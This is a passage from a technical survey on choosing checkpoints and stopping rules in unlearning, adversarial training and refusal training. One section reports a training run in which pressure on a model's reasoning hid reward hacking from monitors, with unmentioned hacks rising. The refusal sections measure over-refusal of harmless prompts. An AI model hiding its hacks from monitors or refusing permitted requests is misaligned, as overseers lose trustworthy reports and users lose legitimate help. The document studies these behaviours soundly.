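Some papers choose the epoch with the best forget quality. Zhang and colleagues did this in their main comparison on TOFU, where they trained twelve methods for ten epochs and plotted each at its best epoch. Maini and colleagues instead fixed the number of epochs at five.

Forget quality is a p-value, and reporting the highest of several changes what it means. Researchers in most fields want a low p-value, but in unlearning a high one counts as success, so they may be tempted to pick the epoch at which the test fails to detect a difference. Suppose an imperfectly unlearned model has a 20% chance of exceeding 0.05 at any one epoch. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one epoch passes is 89%. Even for a model that matches the retrained one perfectly, the median p-value would rise from 0.5 for one epoch to 0.93 for the best of ten. The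 true effect is smaller because all ten tests use the same questions and the same retrained model.

The highest p-value can also come from a real but brief match, when a model passes close to the retrained one before it collapses. On TOFU's 1% split, Zhang and colleagues tested after every update and found that gradient ascent had its best forget quality at the sixth update, then deteriorated sharply. A user would need the retrained model for comparison to stop at that peak, and anyone who had that model could deploy it instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the right stopping time varies from case to case without a discernible pattern.

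Reporting peak scores distorts the ranking of methods less than it distorts the scores. Every method had the same ten epochs, and taking the peak helps an unstable method like gradient ascent more than NPO, whose forget quality levelled off and stayed high. On the 5% split, only the NPO-based methods had a forget quality above 0.05, even though each rival was shown at its best. The peak values are still likely to be too high.

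Zhang and colleagues averaged forget quality over five seeds and treated values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Forget quality is a p-value, and an average of p-values is not itself a p-value. If one seed has a forget quality of 0.9 and the other four have 0.001, the average is 0.18, which is above the threshold even though four of the five models fell below it.

### Why the forget set is hard to hold out

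Researchers usually guard against selection bias by dividing the data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the *validation set*) to choose a checkpoint, and report results on the third (the *test set*). This works for utility, because the retain set and general-knowledge questions can be divided this way.

Holding out a test set doesn't work as well for forgetting, because the test has to cover the same forget set that is used for unlearning. If a hundred people ask a company to delete their records, the company can't leave thirty of them out of the unlearning run to use as a test set. Those thirty people's records would still be in the model, and success on the other seventy would be weak evidence about them.

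Researchers can still choose a checkpoint on one set of examples and report its score on another, even if the model trains on both. This removes luck in the choice of questions, but it can't show whether the model has only learned to avoid the exact text it trained on. To test that, they need new wordings of the same facts. They can also develop a method on one forget set and test it on another, as both unlearning contests did, to see whether the tuning carries over to a new request.

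### Ranking checkpoints and ending a run

Researchers who hold out validation data must still choose which score to compute on it. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested different choices on ordinary classifiers. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image datasets, using three training losses. Each time, they chose a checkpoint either by one of those losses or by the measure they would report, such as accuracy.

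They also compared two ways of using the validation score. In one, they trained to the end and then picked the checkpoint with the best score. In the other, called *early stopping*, they ended training once the score had gone 20 epochs without improving and kept the best checkpoint up to that point. They measured what each choice lost as

gap = (best test score in the full run − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score in the full run

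The table shows the 95th percentile of this gap, the level that the worst 5% of runs exceeded. All the models were trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving rare and common classes equal weight.

| Data and final measure | Checkpoint chosen by | Gap, full run | Gap, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31% | 34% |
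| Tables, macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17% | 43% |
| Images, accuracy | Cross-entropy | 18% | 18% |
| Images, accuracy | Accuracy | 2% | 3% |

In the tables, macro-F1 was the better metric for choosing a checkpoint from a finished run but the worse one for deciding when to stop training. The most extreme case was image models trained with a less common loss, where the gap for macro-F1 rose from 4% to 97% under early stopping. This is probably because macro-F1 changes only when a prediction changes class, so it can stay flat while the model is still improving. The stopping rule does not count a tie as an improvement, and a patience of 20 epochs is short for runs of up to 20,000.

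The gaps probably overstate the loss, because they are measured against the best test score in a run, which has selection bias. It is the maximum of many noisy scores, so even a perfect way of choosing would appear to fall short of it. The smallest tables have about 1,000 rows, which leaves only about 100 for each test. The bias should matter less when comparing criteria, because they are all measured against the same best score.

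Apicella and colleagues did not test language models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to them, but their distinction does apply to unlearning. MUSE uses one utility score both to end a run and to pick the checkpoint, so a single score that is low by chance can end the run before later checkpoints are produced. Saving checkpoints over the full run takes more computation but avoids that risk.

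### Separating the choice from the report

*H2DF* fixed its selection rule before the full evaluation. The rule aims for a set share of examples below their target bands, so it doesn't directly select for a high score. For the one seed with full results, the retain-set loss was 1.60 on the validation examples and 1.67 on the full set, and the share of forget-set examples inside their bands was 12.5% and 13.1%, respectively. The checkpoint looked only slightly better during selection than afterwards.

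Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, separated the two steps in a different way. Their evaluation protocol, LENS, tests whether unlearning can stop a model from repeating a political narrative, such as the claim that NATO forced Russia into war with Ukraine. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps, for up to 260 steps, and scored each on 15 answers with

SCE = s(1 − g)²

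Here s is the fraction by which unlearning reduced the number of answers that repeat the narrative, and g is the share of answers that are broken or empty. If 10 of 15 answers repeated the narrative before unlearning and 2 usable ones do so afterwards, s is 0.8. If 3 of the 15 new answers are broken, g is 0.2 and the SCE is 0.51. The researchers read sample outputs, froze their choice of checkpoint, and then tested it on 150 prompts.

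With only 15 answers, luck matters a great deal. A model that still repeats the narrative 20% of the time has a 3.5% chance of never repeating it in 15 answers. Among 26 such checkpoints with independent results, there is a 61% chance that at least one never repeats it. The larger test is not fully separate from the selection, but it corrects most of this error because the 15 selection prompts make up only a tenth of it. If the chosen model repeated the narrative in none of those 15 answers and in 20% of the other 135, the reported rate would be 18%.

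LENS also shows how much results depend on whether models are tested with the training prompts. Makovska and Fletcher built their forget sets from answers to direct questions about each narrative. On direct questions, the chosen checkpoints repeated the Ukraine narrative 74% less often than the original models did, and a narrative about the United States abandoning Taiwan 77% less often. When the prompts asked the models to compare competing explanations, the reductions were 70% and 58%. The forgetting carried over to new wordings, but testing only with direct questions would have overstated it, especially for Taiwan.

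A careful split can't correct a flaw in the score itself. One model had a perfect SCE of 1.000 on the Taiwan narrative, but its perplexity on retain-set answers was 220, about 118 times the original model's. SCE does not measure this damage, which Makovska and Fletcher report separately. They also used an automatic classifier to count answers that repeat a narrative. In a check against 381 hand-labelled answers, it missed about a quarter of those that mainly endorsed the narrative. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest count can therefore favour one whose endorsements the classifier misses, so it is worth reading the outputs before making the choice final.

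Choosing a checkpoint by membership inference has the same weakness. When Gulati and Wunder tested unlearning on book excerpts, an aggressive form of gradient ascent came closer to an AUC of 0.5 than the retrained models (0.501 against 0.523), even though it collapsed on two of three seeds.

They protect against this by judging every seed separately. A setting passes if all three of its models meet every criterion, fails if none of them does, and is otherwise inconclusive. A good run therefore can't compensate for a bad one. If each model has a 50% chance of passing, the best of three will pass 88% of the time, but all three will pass only 12.5% of the time. Fairly reliable methods will also often fall short of a pass under this rule. If each model has an 80% chance of passing, all three will pass only about half the time.

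Judging seeds separately doesn't remove the advantage of trying many settings. If ten settings each have a 12.5% chance of passing on all three seeds, and their results are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one does. Gulati and Wunder fixed their thresholds before the confirmatory runs, and they label the exploratory runs and later refinements as such. Selection bias can't explain their main result, that no approximate method passed, because a wider search makes a lucky pass more likely. Finding none is therefore stronger evidence against the settings they tried.

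### Training on the measured quantity

Choosing among checkpoints can exploit a flawed measure only as far as the saved checkpoints differ. Training on the measure can do much more harm, because every update can move the model further towards a good score. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (the text it produces while working towards an answer), and Google looked at how this affected *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

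Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only that text. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

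If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although the evidence comes from one small run. A researcher who chose the checkpoint with the fewest mentions of hacking would probably have picked one from near the end of the run, when the model left the most hacks unmentioned.

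## Early stopping in adversarial training

Adversarial training also trains a model directly for what the test measures, resistance to an attack. But training an image classifier this way for too long can worsen its test score. Researchers once credited a new algorithm with a large gain that came mostly from stopping earlier and other training settings.

### The attack inside the training loop

Finding the exact inner maximum of the min-max objective, the attacker's most damaging δ, is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

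1. Start from a small random alteration of the image.
2. Work out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Shift every pixel value by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Trim any total shift that exceeds the limit, then repeat from step 2.

Each round replaces δ with

clip(δ + α × sign(∇ℓ), −ε, ε)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size and ε is the limit. Rice and colleagues normally used ten rounds, with α at 2/255 and ε at 8/255. The defender then updates the classifier on the altered images. PGD can miss the most damaging alteration, so the robust error it finds is a lower bound, and a better attack may find a higher one.

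### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a large classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on the test images fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this *robust overfitting* and found it on all four datasets they tried (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet).

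| Dataset and limit | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Standard error, best | Standard error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

"Best" means the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the test set. On the first three datasets, standard error was slightly lower at the end of training than at that checkpoint, so a researcher who tracked only standard error would have seen no reason to stop.

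The ImageNet gap is the largest, but it is harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training a published robust model that started at 66.4% robust error. Standard error rose by 13.5 points as well, so the model was getting worse at classifying images in general. Its robust error also varied widely between epochs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five.

Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent robust overfitting, and it made the best checkpoint worse. A short run can avoid the problem, though. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a one-step attack, which needs less compute, reached a best robust error of 53.7% but ended at 59.8%. A 50-epoch run whose learning rate rose and then fell to zero ended at 53.2%. Rice and colleagues had to choose the number of epochs carefully to get this result, so the length of the schedule served as a stopping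 rule.

### The TRADES comparison

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over δ of ℓ(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term penalises wrong answers on the unaltered image. The second penalises changes in the classifier's prediction under attack, with a weight of 1/λ. The paper reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.0% for a model trained by the standard method. Researchers generally saw this as a substantial algorithmic advance.

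The TRADES paper gives the training length as 100 epochs, and its pseudocode trains until convergence. But the published code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues reproduced the 100-epoch run, the checkpoint just after that cut was the best. They then trained TRADES on a 200-epoch schedule, and its robust test error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end.

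Their appendix gives a slightly higher figure for the best TRADES checkpoint, which matches the result under their own, stronger version of PGD. With that figure, the comparison is:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

The best TRADES checkpoint beats the standard method's final checkpoint by 6.4 points. When both methods use their best checkpoints, the standard method leads by 1.8 points. When both use their final checkpoints, TRADES leads by 0.8 points, which is small enough to come from a difference in how the attacks were implemented.

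Rice and colleagues' main comparison, 43.2% robust error for the standard method and 43.4% for TRADES, uses a different version of the attack for each figure. Under the version from the TRADES paper, the early-stopped standard model had 42.3% robust error, 1.1 points lower than TRADES. Rice and colleagues describe the two networks as identical, but they report a depth of 28 layers for theirs, while the TRADES paper reports 34. If both depths are right, the standard method did slightly better with a smaller network.

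This is strong evidence that the published gap was a poor measure of the difference between the two algorithms. It also shows that TRADES itself is prone to robust overfitting. It is much weaker evidence that TRADES has no advantage, because the remaining differences are small and the two methods also differed in other settings.

Rice and colleagues had picked the best checkpoints by their test scores, which can exaggerate a result. To measure this effect, they set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network. That checkpoint had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The selection bias was therefore tiny compared with the loss from training too long.

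They also looked for an alternative to early stopping. Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images left the smaller network with a final robust error of 48.8% or more. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by another classifier, lowered the average robust error over the last five epochs to 47.1% and that of the best checkpoint to 40.2%. Robust error in that run varied too much between epochs for the last checkpoint to be reliable, so even the most successful remedy worked best with early stopping.

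### Weight decay and other overlooked settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings behind 21 published methods. Training ran for between 30 and 300 epochs, and only two methods, TRADES and the one studied by Rice and colleagues, stopped it early. The methods also used three values of *weight decay*, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every update to discourage overfitting.

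Pang and colleagues reran the standard method and TRADES with different weight decay. The table shows *robust accuracy*, which is 100% minus robust error, for the same 34-layer network. AutoAttack is a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone.

| Weight decay | Standard, PGD | Standard, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 49.5% | 46.4% | – |
| 0.0002 | 52.1% | 48.7% | 50.9% |
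| 0.0005 | 56.6% | 52.2% | 53.8% |

They warn in the abstract that a slightly different weight decay can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 points. This is true under PGD, where the spread is 7.2 points, but not under AutoAttack, where it is 5.8. Ordinary accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points, so it would not have revealed the problem. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best PGD score, so the difference remains even with early stopping. Lower weight decay made the network learn faster at first and overfit sooner.

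They also say that raising TRADES's weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by about 4 points. Only one of their six comparisons, on a wider network, came close to that, with a gain of 3.8 points. The other five show gains of 2.0 to 3.0 points, though even 2 points can decide a ranking.

These results change the assessment of TRADES, which beats the standard method by 2.2 points when both use a weight decay of 0.0002 and by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. But the standard method at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002, and Pang and colleagues found that Rice and colleagues' study used the first value and the TRADES code used the second. The original comparison favoured TRADES because only TRADES stopped early, and the correction probably favoured the standard method because of weight decay.

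On this evidence, TRADES leads the standard method by about 2 points under AutoAttack, far less than the 9.6 points first reported. Its ordinary accuracy is also about 2 points lower than the standard method's at the same weight decay, so part of that lead may reflect a different balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

### A standard attack

Pang and colleagues also tested a different kind of early stopping, which ends the attack on each training image sooner. In one version, ordinary accuracy rose by 4.0 points, while robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points under PGD but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack. Testing with a weaker attack such as PGD can therefore understate how much a training choice reduces robustness.

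*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks designed to leave evaluators fewer choices. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer, and one uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of them, often by more than 10 points.

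Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on this attack. They set the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, and run the evaluation themselves. They exclude models that give an attacker no usable gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while classifying, since such models can defeat standard attacks without being robust. A new entry needs a public paper and a checkpoint that the organisers can test.

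AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. It reduced one model's robust accuracy from a published 52.4% to 18.5%, but when Croce and colleagues ran the gradient-free attack with 30 restarts, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. This decides first place on CIFAR-10. One entry would rank first with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the model reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, below the leader's 73.71%.

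Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented the leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that the model misclassified, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Some looked like a different object. Even an ideal classifier would therefore have some robust error on this benchmark.

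### Which training choices stay open

RobustBench standardises the attack but lets entrants train as they like. Its tables list the architecture, the venue and whether the model used extra data, with notes on synthetic images. They have no column for the number of epochs, the stopping rule, the weight decay or the images used to choose the checkpoint. The tables are enough for someone who wants to download the most robust model available, but a researcher comparing training methods has to find those details elsewhere.

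RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard ranks the model from Rice and colleagues last of 38, with 18.95% robust accuracy and 53.83% standard accuracy. In their paper, the best CIFAR-100 checkpoint had 28.1% robust accuracy under PGD and 52.7% standard accuracy, while the final model had 21.4% and 54.1%. Even allowing for RobustBench's use of AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, the leaderboard entry looks much more like the final model. If it is the final model, the paper that made the case for early stopping is represented by a model that trained too long, and the leaderboard doesn't indicate this.

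### More data and larger models

When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, the gap between the best and final robust error only narrowed from 8.2 to 7 points. The best error fell from 43.2% to 41.8%, and the final error fell from 51.4% to 48.8%.

Adding training data has helped far more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added images generated by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training data. Each run lasted 400 epochs, with the same number of images per epoch. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD.

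| Synthetic images | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66% | 46.47% | 9.19 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96% | 50.02% | 6.94 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85% | 54.95% | 4.90 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69% | 60.32% | 1.37 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85% | 63.69% | 0.16 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35% | 65.23% | 0.12 |

For a model trained without synthetic images, switching from the last checkpoint to early stopping helped slightly more than adding 100,000 synthetic images and still keeping the last checkpoint. With 500,000 or more synthetic images, the stopping rule made almost no difference within a run.

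Run length still mattered, but longer runs now gave better results when synthetic images were added. With 20 million synthetic images, the chosen checkpoint had 64.65% robust accuracy in a 400-epoch run and 68.43% in a 2,400-epoch run. Without synthetic images, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 55.23% to 53.86%. A fixed budget of 400 epochs would therefore understate the robustness of a method that trains on plenty of data, while a long budget without early stopping would lower the reported robustness of one that has only the original images.

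Overfitting also depends on the quality of the synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, and nearly all of those runs used each image only once. Overfitting still began sooner when the images were of lower quality. Adding more images from a poor generator may therefore not remove the need for a stopping rule.

Recent work still treats robust overfitting as an unsolved problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found it again on CIFAR-10, where it was severe at larger attack limits and less pronounced at 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging (averaging the weights from different points in training) only partly relieve. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier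 Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes synthetic images from diffusion models as arguably the best remedy so far.

Some theory supports this. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, a model can fit its training data completely and still be robust if it has enough examples and their useful signal is strong enough relative to the noise. Its experiments on artificial data used at most 22 training examples, so they illustrate the condition but don't show how many photographs would be needed to meet it. Changing the objective may also prevent robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust overfitting disappeared when the attacker and the defender optimised different quantities instead of the same loss.

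These results suggest that robust overfitting persists when data is limited and the attack limit is large, and that it nearly vanishes on CIFAR-10 with about ten times the original 50,000 images. There is less evidence for larger datasets and other kinds of model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model that handles images and text to resist attacks. Training ran for 9,000 steps, but the paper's opening figure uses a checkpoint from step 4,500. The paper also shows how stopping early changed its results.

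### How researchers choose checkpoints now

Some papers report results for two checkpoints. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives its method's robust accuracy under PGD as 60.44% at the best checkpoint and 59.70% at the last, so the choice of checkpoint changes the result by only 0.74 percentage points.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows a stricter benchmark protocol that trains for 100 epochs, selects the checkpoint with a PGD attack on validation images, and reports accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set. Selection and reporting therefore use different images and attacks. Over four runs, the paper's method averaged 50.45% robust accuracy, 0.46 points more than the strongest published fast method. Pang and colleagues found that changing weight decay shifted AutoAttack results by more than ten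 times that lead, so a comparison this close means little unless the other settings match.

Neither approach limits how much ordinary accuracy a method may give up. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) adds such a limit for models that recognise where a photograph was taken. If Cₑ is ordinary accuracy after epoch e, C₀ is accuracy before the robustness training and Sₑ is accuracy under attack, the rule selects

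the epoch e with the highest Sₑ, among those with C₀ − Cₑ ≤ b

where b is the largest loss the user will accept. If every epoch exceeds the limit, the rule returns the original model, whereas MUSE's rule for unlearning keeps the first checkpoint that has crossed the line. The paper applies the same rule to its baseline and also reports the most robust checkpoint without any limit. Because the limit applies to validation images, the loss on test images can be larger, and the paper reports that loss beside every robustness score.

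## Refusal rates and where refusal training settles

Refusal training also needs a limit on lost utility, because a developer who measures only how often a model refuses harmful requests can keep making the model look safer by training it to refuse more harmless requests too.

Refusal training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with refusals, and each update makes a refusal more likely after similar requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Either way, the model has to generalise from a limited set of examples, which can lead it to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

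### A cutoff that moves

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, offers a simple model of the problem. Suppose a language model scores every request for perceived harm and refuses those above a cutoff. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. These numbers are invented, and a real language model need not work this way.

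| Cutoff | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% |

The refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 69% to 98% only because the model refuses more readily. The two distributions stay fixed, so the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who looked only at the harmful requests would mistake this for steady progress.

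The distance between the two means can be worked out from the refusal rates:

separation = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. At a cutoff of 1, the two values are 1 and −1, so the separation is 2, as it is at every other cutoff. Training that increases the separation makes the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Training that only lowers the cutoff reduces harmful answers but increases unnecessary refusals, which may still be worthwhile if a harmful answer would do much more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

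### Measuring both rates

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" They then changed a few words in these to produce 200 prompts that a model should refuse. They tested three models, two of them both with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The table gives the share of prompts that each model fully refused, according to human annotators, and adds the separation these rates imply.

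| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B without it | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 |

Llama 2 with its system prompt refused the most harmful prompts, but the system prompt seems to have done little except lower the model's cutoff for refusing. Meta removed the prompt after criticism that included an early version of this study. Mistral's safety prompt also lowered the cutoff and probably made the model better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, although the figure for the model without it is based on only two refused harmless prompts. GPT-4 refused as many harmful prompts as Llama 2 did without its system prompt, and fewer than half as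 many harmless ones.

The grading method also affects these rates. For Mistral with its safety prompt, a program that searched for typical refusal phrases counted 67% of harmful prompts as refused, about 20 percentage points fewer than the annotators. The same program counted GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with an apology.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer models answer almost all of XSTest's harmless prompts, and it introduces a harder test. One language model wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each as five similar-sounding harmless ones, then three other models voted on whether the rewrites were really harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts.

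Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship in their audit of 21 models. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. A small change in a model's cutoff for refusing affects whether it answers many borderline prompts, but most models will answer an obviously harmless prompt wherever their cutoff is.

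OR-Bench has examples both of models refusing less overall and of a model better at telling harmless prompts from toxic ones. Three successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57%, 38% and 13% of the hard harmless prompts, but Cui and colleagues say the later releases also answered more toxic prompts. The last release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. GPT-4 Turbo also refused 13% of the hard harmless prompts but refused 96.5% of the toxic ones, so it was much better at telling them apart.

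A system prompt that asked for helpful and safe answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate by about 35 points on toxic prompts and 55 points on harmless ones, which left its separation at about 1.4. The same prompt raised Mistral Large's refusal rate by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only 10 points on harmless ones, which increased its separation from about 1.9 to 2.3.

The hard set may inflate GPT-4 Turbo's score, because that model was one of the three that voted on which prompts were harmless. Cui and colleagues also estimate that 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic, or about 1,440 of the 80,000, which is more than the whole hard set contains. Models probably refuse these mislabelled prompts more often than the others, so the hard set may contain a disproportionate share of them, and a model would lose points for correctly refusing them.

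### The share of safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones, most of them paired with refusals. With 500 to 1,000 of these safety examples, the models gave far fewer harmful answers. With 2,000, about 9% of the mix, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

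The model's overcaution didn't show up on general benchmarks. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000, so the overcautious model would have passed a minimum threshold for general capability.

The number of training steps matters for a similar reason. Bianchi and colleagues trained for four epochs, so training on the largest mix included 8,000 safety examples, counting repeats. Stopping after one epoch would have reduced that to 2,000.

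They chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, measured every 50 steps on 500 examples drawn at random from the training data. About 45 of those would be safety examples in the largest mix, and two or three in the smallest. None would be a harmless prompt written to sound dangerous, so validation loss was unlikely to reveal over-refusal.

### The cost limit in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a safety target directly instead of adjusting the mix of examples. They train two models on human judgements: a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. A cost of 0 marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the full objective as

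maximise E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here x is a prompt, y the answer, π_θ the model being trained and π_ref a frozen reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference, and τ is the cost limit. During training, the method multiplies the cost by a weight λ, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

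The limit, τ, largely determines how cautious the trained model will be. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two. The cost model estimates that an answer with a cost of 0 has a 50% chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −3 about a 5% chance. Over the three rounds, harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on the researchers' test prompts, and human judges also rated the model as more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the stricter limit alone, because the researchers also added new attack prompts after the first round.

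"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" compares its method with training that uses a fixed weight on cost, testing seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses. This suggests that Safe RLHF did more than strike a different balance between the two. But the comparison used overall ratings of helpfulness, which don't show how often the model refused harmless requests.

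The limit applies only to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, so a model that gives a clearly harmful answer one time in ten could still meet the strictest limit. The original goal was to keep the cost of every answer at or below 0, but Dai and colleagues replaced it with an average because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee even the average limit. For ordinary fine-tuning, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often a model becomes less safe instead of its average safety loss.

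### Drift from the starting model

The penalty in this objective uses the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The average is over answers y from the trained model. A large β keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, including which requests it refuses and which it answers, while a small β lets it move further towards answers with higher reward.

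Researchers often plot reward against KL divergence from the starting model, with a point for each checkpoint. Reward tends to rise as a model drifts from its starting point, so a method can score higher just because it trained for longer or had a weaker KL penalty. Comparing methods at the same KL removes that advantage. A large KL can also be a sign that the model has learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

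Two training runs with the same KL can still differ in utility. Suppose a model at first refuses 10% of both harmful and borderline harmless requests, and each group makes up a tenth of all prompts. One run raises refusals of harmful requests to 90% and leaves the other group unchanged. A second run raises only refusals of borderline harmless requests to 90%. Counting only the choice between refusing and answering, both runs have a KL of about 0.18, but the first makes the model safer and the second makes it less useful. A run that only changed the model's usual greeting could have the same KL.

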